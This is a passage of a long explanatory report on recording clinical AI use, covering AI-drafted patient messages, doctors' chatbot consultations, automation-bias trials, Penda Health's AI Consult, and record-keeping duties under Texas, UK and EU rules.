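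A notice would not have corrected any of the 52 messages either. It might have led a worried parent to call, but this is a guess. The April version of the bill would have given patients more information with little added burden, and clinics can still follow it voluntarily. A mark in the chart would be more useful than a patient notice to a doctor who opens the message thread later. The record system could add the mark automatically, since NYU's logs already showed which drafts clinicians had used.

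### How patients react when they are told

Some evidence supports the fear that disclosure will damage patients' trust, but the effect is small. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in late 2023. The 1,455 respondents read replies to invented messages about a prescription refill, a drug's side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors had written some of the replies and a language model the others. The researchers labeled each reply as written by a human or by AI, or left it unlabeled, and some of the labels were false.

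Respondents preferred the AI's text, rating it 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 higher for feeling cared for on a five-point scale. But they were slightly less satisfied when a reply was labelled as AI, by 0.13 points compared with a human label and 0.09 compared with no label. Replies labelled as AI satisfied 78% of respondents, against 82% with a human label and 81% with no label. The seriousness of the topic did not significantly change the effect of the label.

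Messages labeled as human-written and messages with no label received statistically indistinguishable scores. Cavalier and colleagues think this may be because patients assume a human author unless someone tells them otherwise. A patient who receives a message exempt from AB 3030's disclosure requirement will therefore probably believe the doctor wrote it.

When patients were asked to rank five ways of disclosing AI, a third of those who answered put this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." It was the most popular wording, but it tells patients the least about who wrote the message. It would be untrue for a draft that Dr. T. sent unchanged. It would probably not satisfy AB 3030 for an unreviewed message either, because the notice must indicate that generative AI produced the text.

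The Duke respondents were volunteers, mostly well educated, with a median age of 57, and they rated invented exchanges from 2023. More recent findings are similar. In interviews with 40 patients at an academic medical centre, nearly all wanted a clinician to review AI drafts and most wanted to know when AI had written one, according to TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages*. AB 3030 encourages clinician review, but no longer requires disclosure once that review has taken place. In a survey of 1,185 patients, also reported by TechTarget, 57.4% preferred a quicker AI reply on logistical matters such as booking, but 63.1% would wait for a professional to answer a medical question. The law makes much the same distinction between clerical and clinical messages. Refills are harder to classify. The survey counted them as logistics, but a refill request from a patient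 whose symptoms have changed is a clinical question.

### Software that answers the patient directly

The notice rule applies in full when no clinician reads the reply. Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues (2026), in *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, let 131 patients at UC San Diego use a test copy of the portal to ask an Epic assistant about their own test results. Of these patients, 76.9% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. One patient, whose report listed several polyps in the colon, asked how much to worry. The researchers comment that the tissue result was reassuring but that the size of one polyp still called for follow-up, and that patients may need help asking about such things.

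If a California clinic offered this assistant to its patients, the notice would have to stay on the screen throughout the chat, but AB 3030 would not require the clinic to keep the chat. The researchers in the San Diego study checked some answers at the start but did not log the assistant's output or systematically review it for errors. Epic has since begun testing the assistant on thousands of simulated conversations, which should improve its answers in general. But if a patient skipped a follow-up colonoscopy after such a chat, her doctor would still need to know what the assistant had told her, and without a log there would be no copy of its answer.

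## Chatbots consulted outside the record

A clinic can choose to log what the AI assistant in its patient portal tells patients, but a doctor who asks a chatbot about a patient on her own phone leaves no record in any system the hospital controls. Some doctors use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and others use medical reference tools such as OpenEvidence, which searches journals and guidelines and writes an answer with links to its sources. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*, which relays a report by NBC News, describes a doctor who used OpenEvidence to check whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal side effect of a drug, and another who used it to confirm that a spinal fracture needed a CT scan rather than an X-ray.

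### How many clinicians use them

Surveys show that use is growing fast, but their estimates of how common it is differ. According to the AMA's *Physician AI Sentiment Report*, the share of US physicians who use AI to summarise research and standards of care rose by 26 percentage points between 2024 and 2026. Doximity's *2026 AI Report* (2026), from a company that runs an online network for doctors, puts the use of AI for literature search at 35% in January 2026, up from 22% nine months earlier.

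Other figures are far higher. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, in which 92% used generative AI in their practice and 83% used ChatGPT. OpenEvidence claims that nearly 65% of US physicians used its service in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters. Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions asked, since summarising research is only one use of a chatbot, and OpenEvidence has an incentive to report high usage of its own service. Wolters Kluwer, which owns the reference work UpToDate, also has a commercial interest. Its *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that the share of doctors using AI several times a day rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026.

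It is harder to find out how often clinicians use AI tools that their hospital has not approved. *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots* (Ruprecht, CNN, 2026) reports from interviews that many doctors use unauthorised chatbots, or "shadow AIs", but gives no figure. The best figure is from a single academic hospital that had endorsed no AI tool. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues) surveyed all 70 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who looked after its inpatients in August and September 2025. Of the 54 who replied, 36 (67%) used AI, most of them for fewer than a quarter of their patients. Twenty-eight named OpenEvidence and only four named ChatGPT, but each person could name only one tool, so the survey would have missed anyone who used ChatGPT as a second choice.

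A hospital doesn't necessarily forbid a tool it hasn't endorsed, and many clinicians may not know which rule applies to them. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* found that, among clinicians who knew their organisation had AI policies, only 51% knew of a list of approved and unapproved tools, and 22% knew of a policy dividing responsibility between clinicians and AI.

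Nobody seems to have measured how often doctors note chatbot consultations in the chart. The rate is probably low, because doctors have never had to record every reference they look up, and a doctor who isn't sure she was allowed to use a chatbot has a reason to leave it out.

### What a question on a phone leaves behind

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department at night with chest pain. His EKG and blood tests are normal and the pain has eased. The doctor, who has nine other patients, types into her phone, "Man, 58, chest pain, normal EKG and bloods, history of reflux, likely cause?" She leaves out that the pain started suddenly and went through to his back. The chatbot lists acid reflux first, and she sends him home with an antacid. At 6 a.m. he collapses with a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. Her note, "Chest pain, EKG and bloods normal,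 likely reflux," doesn't mention the chatbot.

The hospital cannot answer any of the four questions from its own files. Its audit log shows when she opened the chart, but not that she was also using her phone. She may remember which app she used but not know which version of the model answered. The answer and the time it was given are stored only in her app account, if she or the company has kept them. Her reason is in the note, but the note doesn't show that she consulted a chatbot.

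An investigator would also need to see the question the doctor typed. The sepsis model takes its data from the chart, so the hospital can reconstruct the data behind a score. A chatbot on a phone has only what the doctor types, and in this case the omitted back pain matters more than anything in the reply. An expert who saw only the answer might call it bad advice, but might consider it reasonable after reading the question.

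How long a chatbot exchange is kept depends mainly on the company's terms, the type of account and what the user deletes. The federal minimum retention period for hospital records would not normally cover a doctor's personal account, and if doctors sign up individually, the hospital has no contract in which to set a retention period.

It is hard to predict how courts will treat these histories in malpractice cases. The hospital doesn't control the doctor's account, so the family's lawyer would have to ask the doctor for the history or subpoena the company. The lawyer would first have to find out that the exchange took place, and since the chart doesn't mention it, the only way may be to ask the doctor under oath. If she deletes the history once a claim is under way, she could be accused of destroying evidence. Keeping it could help her, for instance if it showed that she had typed in the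 back pain and still got the same answer.

Privacy advice makes chatbot use harder to trace. MaineHealth, a hospital system, tells doctors not to enter protected health information into OpenEvidence, according to Mint. Iliana Peters, a lawyer who used to lead enforcement of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, told CNN that doctors are wrong to think a chatbot's claim of "HIPAA compliance" makes uploading patient data safe. Doctors should follow that advice, but a question without a name or record number is hard to match to a patient two years later, except by its time and wording. A line in the patient's note would link the question to the patient without sending the patient's identity to anyone.

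### Trials of good and bad advice

The missing record matters more if the chatbot's answers change what doctors decide. Several trials have tested this by giving physicians written cases and having experts score their reasoning. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians conventional resources, with or without access to GPT-4. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a similar comparison in Pakistan, where 58 physicians completed the trial after being trained to use AI.

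Two other trials varied the quality of the advice or the warnings that came with it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which all 72 physicians could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the judgments of three other models.

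| Physicians | Comparison | Diagnostic reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | GPT-4 plus conventional resources, or conventional resources alone | 76% against 74%, not a significant difference |
| 58 | AI model plus conventional resources, or conventional resources alone | 71.4% against 42.6% |
| 44 | Sound ChatGPT advice, or advice with errors in half the cases | 84.9% against 73.3% |
| 72 | Advice with errors in half the cases, with or without accuracy cues | 7.6 points higher with the cues |

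After adjustment, the planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. The share who put the right diagnosis first was 90.5% with sound advice and 76.1% with the faulty advice. These averages probably understate how much a wrong answer hurts the performance of a physician who reads it. Half of the recommendations given to the faulty-advice group were sound, and only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

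However, a good model is wrong far less often than half the time. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have alone. They scored well above the unaided physicians in the earlier Pakistani trial, although the participants and perhaps the cases differed. Sánchez also points out that every participant had taken the course. The trial therefore shows that the training did not prevent the effect, but not how much the training helped.

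Doctors also score lower when they reject good advice. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 scored 92% alone, and in the Pakistani trial with 58 physicians, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both approaches outperformed conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 6.5% of the model's responses contained a clinically significant fabrication. Cardiologists caught most of these, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer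 errors overall.

Reference tools like OpenEvidence cite their sources, which should make errors easier to catch. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with their own citing assistant in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions unaided, then saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

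The citations seemed to help some physicians and mislead others. When the assistant was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source backed the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small and the study was not randomised. Physicians who were already wavering may have been readier to see support in a source. Still, the result weakens the idea that a doctor who clicks through to the papers has independently checked the answer, because a doctor who reads them to see whether they fit the answer may conclude that they do even when it is wrong.

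In all of these studies, the researchers knew what each physician had seen because they had supplied it. In ordinary practice, someone has to keep the AI's answer with the physician's decision, and a tool built into the patient record can do that.

### A consultation tool inside the record

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its first AI tool worked rather like a chatbot. Clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The second version, AI Consult, ran by itself in 2025. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it worked:

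1. When the clinician finished a field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medicines, the record system sent what the clinician had entered to OpenAI's GPT-4o.
2. The model returned a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green meant no concern, yellow was an optional warning, and red opened a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge.
3. The clinician could change the entry or leave it. After a change, the model checked again and the system logged the new colour.

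A visit was "left in red" if its last check was still red. Penda could see the entry before the warning, the warning, and the entry afterwards. Penda also gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the rest, the tool ran in "shadow mode", logging warnings without showing them. This let the researchers compare what clinicians did after seeing a warning with what their colleagues did when the same kind of warning was hidden.

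At first the tool made little difference, with between 35% and 40% of visits ending in red in both groups. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% among the others. The share of visits that started red also fell in the group with the tool, from 45% to 35%, so clinicians were apparently avoiding some mistakes before any warning came.

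The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer history-taking errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups reported no significant difference in how they felt eight days later.

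There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. The raters saw only the record, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the documentation rather than the care. Physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The Gates Foundation then funded a smaller trial whose main measure was patient outcomes. Researchers from outside Penda led it, but three of the authors worked there, and two of those three held stock options in the company. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the analysis. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to an AI or control group and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed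 within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.13). The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so a small benefit remains possible. Notes and treatment plans were better in the AI group.

The trial also shows that a log can record whether clinicians followed an alert without recording why. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of the cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's decision was justified in only 28%. Some clinicians may have had good reasons that they didn't record, because the pop-up asked them only to acknowledge the alert. Korom and colleagues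 say that a visit left in red could mean the clinician didn't see the alert, didn't read it, or read it and disagreed.

An infant who came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult produced several red alerts that recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. This happened early in the rollout, when the alerts did not always appear on the screen and the system did not yet track acknowledgements. The record showed what the tool had recommended, but nobody could establish whether or when the clinician had seen it. In the control group, where the tool ran but its output was hidden from clinicians, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool had flagged the case several times. Running a tool in this "shadow mode" is good research design, but a hospital that does so will also collect warnings that its staff never had a chance to act on, and a family's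 lawyer would want to see them.

A clinical note can omit the tool even when it helped. A clinical officer told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), that the tool helped her detect a whooshing heart sound in an infant that she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Someone reading only the referral would think she had noticed the problem unaided, while Penda's log could show the prompt behind it.

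### Is a chatbot only a quicker textbook?

Brenda McClearn, a lawyer who has defended doctors and hospitals for over 30 years, argues in Chief Healthcare Executive's *The use of artificial intelligence* (2026) that chatbots raise an old problem in a new form. Clinicians have always consulted the literature and services such as UpToDate, and weighed what they read against the patient's circumstances. "For now, AI is no different," she writes. The comparison fits many of the questions clinicians ask. In Bagla's survey, these included questions about rare side effects and the causes of a false-positive urine drug test. Nobody would expect a chart to cite the page of a pharmacology book, and requiring this would make useful notes harder to find among trivial ones.

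But 31 of the 36 AI users in that survey also used it to generate possible diagnoses, and 31 to decide on tests or treatment. A doctor who reads about chest pain in a textbook has to work out which part applies to her patient, whereas a chatbot does that step for her. Using a chatbot this way is more like phoning a specialist. Sánchez describes an experiment that supports this comparison, in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Doctors don't record every corridor conversation, but many do record a colleague's advice when it decides the plan.

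A textbook also stays the same after it is printed. If a doctor relied on a chapter in 2026, an expert witness can open the same edition in 2029 and argue about whether the doctor read it properly. A chatbot may answer the same prompt differently after the company changes the model, or even on the same day. For this reason, Agweyu and colleagues tied their results to a particular release of GPT-4o, published the full instructions they gave it, and plan to deposit the inputs and outputs for 2,000 visits so that others can check them. A doctor who consults a chatbot on her phone has no such record unless she saves the exchange herself.

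Neither difference makes every query worth recording. A reasonable rule is to note the consultation when the doctor described a particular patient and the answer changed or settled the plan. For the man with chest pain, one line would be enough: "Asked chatbot, 02:15, about chest pain with normal EKG and bloods; reflux most likely." Writing this might have made the doctor notice that she had left his back pain out of the question. But a doctor can't always tell whether an answer influenced her, and the rule won't work where hospitals forbid chatbots without offering another tool, because doctors would be admitting in the record that they had broken hospital policy.

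Hospitals can avoid that by supplying a tool that files the question, answer and version automatically. Epic announced such a tool, Art, in August 2025, which suggests diagnoses and orders inside the record. McClearn reports that some clinicians already worry they will be liable for any suggestion they don't explicitly rule out. The fear is understandable, because a tool that lists eight possible diagnoses for every patient would leave seven apparent warnings in each file. As with flags on scans, the hospital could ask for a reason only when the stakes are high, such as when a clinician rejects a suggestion of a torn aorta.

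## Duties to record AI use: Texas, medical boards, the UK and the EU

A hospital can decide for itself when a doctor must explain her response to software, but legislators and regulators have begun to write rules too. Their rules and guidance concern three duties that people often confuse:

- to review the AI's output
- to tell the patient that AI played a part
- to record in the chart that the clinician used AI, and why she followed or rejected it

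Texas law imposes duties to review AI output and to tell patients about its use. A doctor who corrects every line of an AI scribe's draft has reviewed it, and a clinic that prints a notice on its registration form has told its patients, but neither step records anything in the chart about a particular decision. So far, recording the clinician's reasons is mostly a recommendation from regulators, indemnifiers and lawyers.

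### Two Texas laws

Texas passed two relevant laws in 2025, though neither focused on AI in health care, according to the Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* sets rules for electronic health records, and its *H.B. No. 149* is a general law on AI.

| | SB 1188 | HB 149 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
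| Who must act | Practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes | Providers of a health service or treatment, if AI is used in relation to it |
| Review the output | Yes, to the Texas Medical Board's standards for records | No |
| Tell the patient | Yes, with no deadline or set form | Yes, by the day the service or treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency |
| Record AI use or reasons | No | No |
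| Civil penalties | Up to $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a knowing one and $250,000 for knowingly using health information for financial gain | If the provider does not fix the violation within 60 days: $10,000–$12,000 if it was curable, $80,000–$200,000 if not, and $2,000–$40,000 a day if it continues |
| Action against a licence | Possible after three violations | Possible after a finding of violation, if the attorney general recommends it |

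Under SB 1188, "diagnostic purposes" include recommending a diagnosis or a course of treatment from the patient's record. The first version of the bill was stricter, covering "diagnostic or other purposes" and requiring practitioners to check that the AI's information was accurate for that patient before entering it in the record. The final text covers only diagnostic purposes, sets no deadline for the review, and leaves the standard of review to the Texas medical board.

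These changes make it unclear whether the duty applies to an AI scribe that only writes up a conversation. Dan Silverboard, a health-care lawyer at Holland & Knight, thinks it does. In *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* (Shryock, 2026), he says Texas requires providers who use AI to record encounters to verify the result. His reading fits the original bill better than the Act, but verifying the result is sound advice whether or not the law requires it.

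SB 1188 is specific about other contents of the chart. Every record must have a space for the patient's biological sex and an option to note communications about diet and metabolic health in chronic illness. It may not contain the patient's credit score or voter registration. Any algorithm in the record system that helps with treatment decisions must take the patient's recorded sex into account, but the Act doesn't require the record to name the algorithm.

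HB 149 has the more detailed rules on telling patients. The provider must give a conspicuous, plain-language notice even if the use of AI would be obvious. A link to a web page is enough. California requires no notice for messages that a clinician has reviewed, but neither Texas law has such an exemption.

The law is less clear about which tools trigger the notice. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as applying when the patient "interacts with an artificial intelligence system". The statute's health-care clause is broader, applying whenever a provider uses AI "in relation to" a service or treatment, but the notice it prescribes is that the person is interacting with AI. A Texas hospital would have to tell the woman on the surgical ward about her deterioration score on the broad reading,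 but probably not on the association's, because she never interacts with the score.

A cautious hospital can avoid the question by notifying everyone at registration, which would also meet the deadline. But a patient who learns in January that the hospital uses AI doesn't learn that a score changed her treatment in March. (The association also describes SB 1188's penalties as ranging from $5,000 to $250,000. The figures are ceilings, so a court could order less than $5,000.)

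Only the attorney general can enforce HB 149, so patients cannot sue under it. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, data, outputs and known limitations, and of how the provider monitors it. A hospital could supply all of that and still be unable to say what the software recommended for the patient who complained. The attorney general can also ask for other documents that an investigation reasonably needs, but the Act doesn't require anyone to create them.

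Both laws still apply. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 against state regulation of AI set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws, but it does not cancel them, as Chambers explains. Colorado has replaced its broad AI Act, which relied on risk management and impact assessments, with a narrower law that focuses on disclosure and takes effect on 1 January 2027. State legislators seem to find it easier to require notices than records.

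### Medical boards

State medical boards can license and discipline doctors, so doctors have good reason to follow their advice even when it isn't law. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards, adopted guidance on AI in April 2024. Under that guidance, a doctor who departs from the AI's recommendation should document why. A doctor who follows the recommendation should be prepared to give an evidence-based reason, but is not asked to record it in the chart. The federation can't discipline anyone, and each state board decides how far to adopt its advice.

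A doctor who followed this guidance would record only her disagreements with the software. When she agreed with it, the chart would look as if she had reached the conclusion alone. Automation bias does its harm in those cases, so a later reader would most need documentation there, but the federation recommends it only where the software's influence is weakest.

Silverboard, a lawyer, thinks doctors should document whether they used AI, whether they followed its recommendation and why. He cites North Carolina as an example of a state with guidance on the subject. His advice is meant to reduce risk, and ignoring it carries no penalty in itself. A medical board would be more likely to discipline a doctor for careless treatment or generally poor records than for leaving out the name of a tool.

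According to Silverboard, several states give the professional final responsibility for accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation. This relies on professionals being able to judge the recommendation, and they may get worse at that as they use AI. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they used AI routinely, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. This is one before-and-after study, and some other change may explain the drop. But if skills fade, a duty to review will protect patients less over time, and hospitals will need records of what reviewers accepted and rejected to notice the decline.

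### Guidance in the UK

The UK relies mainly on guidance and existing negligence law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, published one on harm caused by AI. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), courts will still apply the usual English test for medical negligence, and NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, will have a non-delegable duty of care when they use AI. A trust can't pass this duty to a supplier, so it would remain answerable to the patient even if the supplier ran the software.

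The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, requires them under its core standards to keep clear and accurate records. These should usually include the findings, the decisions, who made them and who wrote the record. Doctors may fit the level of detail to the circumstances. The list doesn't include software, so it doesn't require doctors to record a decisive AI recommendation, though a doctor could reasonably conclude that one belongs in the notes.

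In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which is mainly about review, NHS England expects clinicians to check and correct a scribe's output before acting on it. That check is very important because, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026), 27 scribes are in use and none is regulated as a medical device.

The fullest UK advice on recording comes from NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England and covers their cost. It divides the work between the organisation and the clinician:

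- The organisation should be able to show which tools were in use at a particular time, in which version, and which literature a tool pointed to. It should also keep a log of contracts and permitted uses, and records of staff training.
- Clinicians should leave an audit trail that includes how they considered the AI's output and any reasons for "following or overriding" it.

Unlike the American federation's advice, this advice applies whether the clinician agrees or disagrees with the AI. It answers most of the four questions, though it doesn't specifically mention when the clinician saw the output. NHS Resolution sets no penalty for ignoring the advice. It continues to cover staff who use an unapproved AI tool, as long as they are treating NHS patients in the course of their jobs, but it does not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. A doctor who leaves the AI out of her notes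 therefore keeps her cover, but the trust may find the claim harder to defend.

NHS Resolution is vaguer about telling patients, which it recommends "where required". The law firm Browne Jacobson argues in *AI liability in healthcare* that patients must know when AI is involved in their care, and warns insurers that consent claims could grow quickly once patients become more aware of it.

In *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery*, two surgeons, Anand and Sinha (2026), recommend a note recording the model's identity and version, its output, whether the clinician accepted or overrode it, and why. They want the version recorded because they consider the manufacturer accountable if an update outside the limits agreed in advance harms a child. Without the version number, a hospital may be unable to prove which update was running.

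The version matters more in the UK because patients will find it hard to sue the manufacturer directly. According to *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026), courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The taskforce thought that the Act would cover AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but generally not AI sold on its own. The Law Commission plans to review this area of law.

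Until the law changes, patients are "far more likely" to sue the NHS organisation than the developer, according to NHS Resolution. It advises organisations to require insurance from manufacturers and to agree on how to recover the cost of a claim. To recover it, a trust would have to prove what the software did, and the signed note alone would rarely be enough.

### The first British claims

Reports of the first UK negligence claims to name AI as a possible factor appeared in September 2026. They are weak evidence about how often AI harms patients, because claims are allegations and the claimants may not yet know whether AI contributed. NHS Resolution doesn't describe any such claim in its guidance. It calls AI "still relatively novel from a claims perspective" and says that no case law has yet clarified the standard of care. It also asks its members to report potential AI claims early, which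 suggests that it expects more of them.

Claims involving AI may be difficult to count. Someone made a freedom-of-information request to NHS Resolution for the number of claims in which software or AI was a primary cause. NHS Resolution lists the request under the title *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities*. If the claims database has no category for AI, a case in which a doctor followed bad advice from software would probably be recorded as an ordinary missed diagnosis, especially if the chart doesn't mention the software.

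Inquests may expose the gap sooner, because a coroner investigates how someone died without waiting for the family to sue. Weightmans' *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026) predicts that coroners will soon start raising concerns about AI in their decisions. The law firm advises hospitals to check whether they could work out, months or years after a death, which product and version ran and how it influenced the decision. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, whose September report the government accepted in full, wants continuous monitoring because the software changes over time. Monitoring can reveal that a model has become less accurate, but not whether a particular doctor relied on it.

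### Logs and liability in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to a binding duty to record, but the duty covers the software's activity, not the doctor's reasons. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. AI that is a regulated medical device, or a safety component of one, may count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device, according to Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026) in *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*. A chatbot on a doctor's phone would normally not count as high-risk.

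A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically while it runs. The organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. That minimum is far too short for a claim as late as the one in *Sampson*.

The Act also requires human oversight. The maker must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, guard against automation bias and reject its output, and the hospital must assign someone competent to oversee it. The FDA's fourth condition for decision support is similar, but in the United States a doctor's ability to check the advice helps to keep software out of device regulation, while the EU requires that ability in software it already regulates. Neither set of rules requires the doctor to record that she checked the advice.

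Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as passed would apply them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that to August 2028.

Few staff may be ready for either date. Popa and colleagues surveyed 109 clinicians, managers, lawyers and IT staff in one Romanian hospital and university network in the spring of 2026. Only 24.8% were familiar with the AI Act, compared with 67.9% for the EU's data protection law. They averaged 11.6 out of 20 on a test of who is responsible for what after an AI error. Those who scored higher tended to be more confident about explaining and reporting such an error (a correlation of 0.49). The respondents were volunteers from a single network, surveyed only once, so the results can't show that teaching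 people the rules would make them report more.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will affect lawsuits sooner. It covers products, including software, marketed from 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer withholds it, the court can presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

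If the new directive covered the AI scribe that recorded "no masses found" after a consultation in which nobody mentioned an examination, the woman's lawyer could ask the court to order the vendor to produce the transcript and the first draft. A vendor that refused would face a presumption against it. The directive therefore gives companies a strong reason to keep evidence that would clear them, though a court would have to decide how to treat files deleted under a company's normal schedule.

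The directive puts much less pressure on hospitals because it is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain. A claim that a doctor relied carelessly on the software therefore still falls under national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make evidence easier to obtain in such claims, but withdrew it in 2025. Patients in the EU may soon find it easier to get the software company's files than to learn why their doctor agreed with the software.

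### Two entries for one decision

In an invented case, a hospital doctor sees a 78-year-old man with newly discovered atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of a stroke. At 10:14 software in the patient's record recommends apixaban, a drug that prevents clots but makes bleeding more dangerous. The man mentions that another hospital treated him three weeks ago for a bleeding stomach ulcer. The software had no access to that hospital's records. The doctor decides not to start apixaban until a second endoscopy, a camera examination of the stomach, shows that the ulcer has healed.

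She could write:

> AI used.

Or she could write:

> Stroke-risk tool v4.2 recommended apixaban at 10:14. I saw the recommendation at 10:16 and did not start the drug because the patient was treated for a bleeding ulcer three weeks ago at another hospital, which is not in our records. I will decide after the repeat endoscopy on 12 May.

The short entry records the use of AI, but it may do more harm than no entry. A colleague who reads it beside a plan without apixaban could easily think the software had advised against the drug. The entry also doesn't identify the tool, and the hospital may use dozens.

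A London case shows that labelling an entry as AI-generated may not stop its errors from affecting care. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?*, a Substack post by rationals, describes a healthy man in his twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening in the summer of 2025. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but an AI summary in his record contained false diagnoses of type 2 diabetes and probable angina and an invented list of medicines. According to the NHS, a member of staff had noticed problems in the draft but was distracted and saved the uncorrected version. The entry was clearly marked as AI-generated, but the false diabetes diagnosis still triggered the invitation. A nurse questioned the entry the next day, at a blood test he had already booked.

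The longer entry covers the four questions. It also records the ulcer for the next doctor, which matters more to the patient than anything about the software. If he has a stroke before the endoscopy, the doctor who wrote the entry can point to the reason she gave at the time, and an expert can judge whether waiting was sensible. The hospital also learns that the tool makes recommendations without information about treatment elsewhere, which it could raise with the vendor.

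The entry has limits as evidence. The doctor wrote it herself, and only a system log could confirm that she saw the recommendation at 10:16. The entry also proves that she knew of the advice, as a radiologist's note about a rejected flag would. Its effect on jurors is untested.

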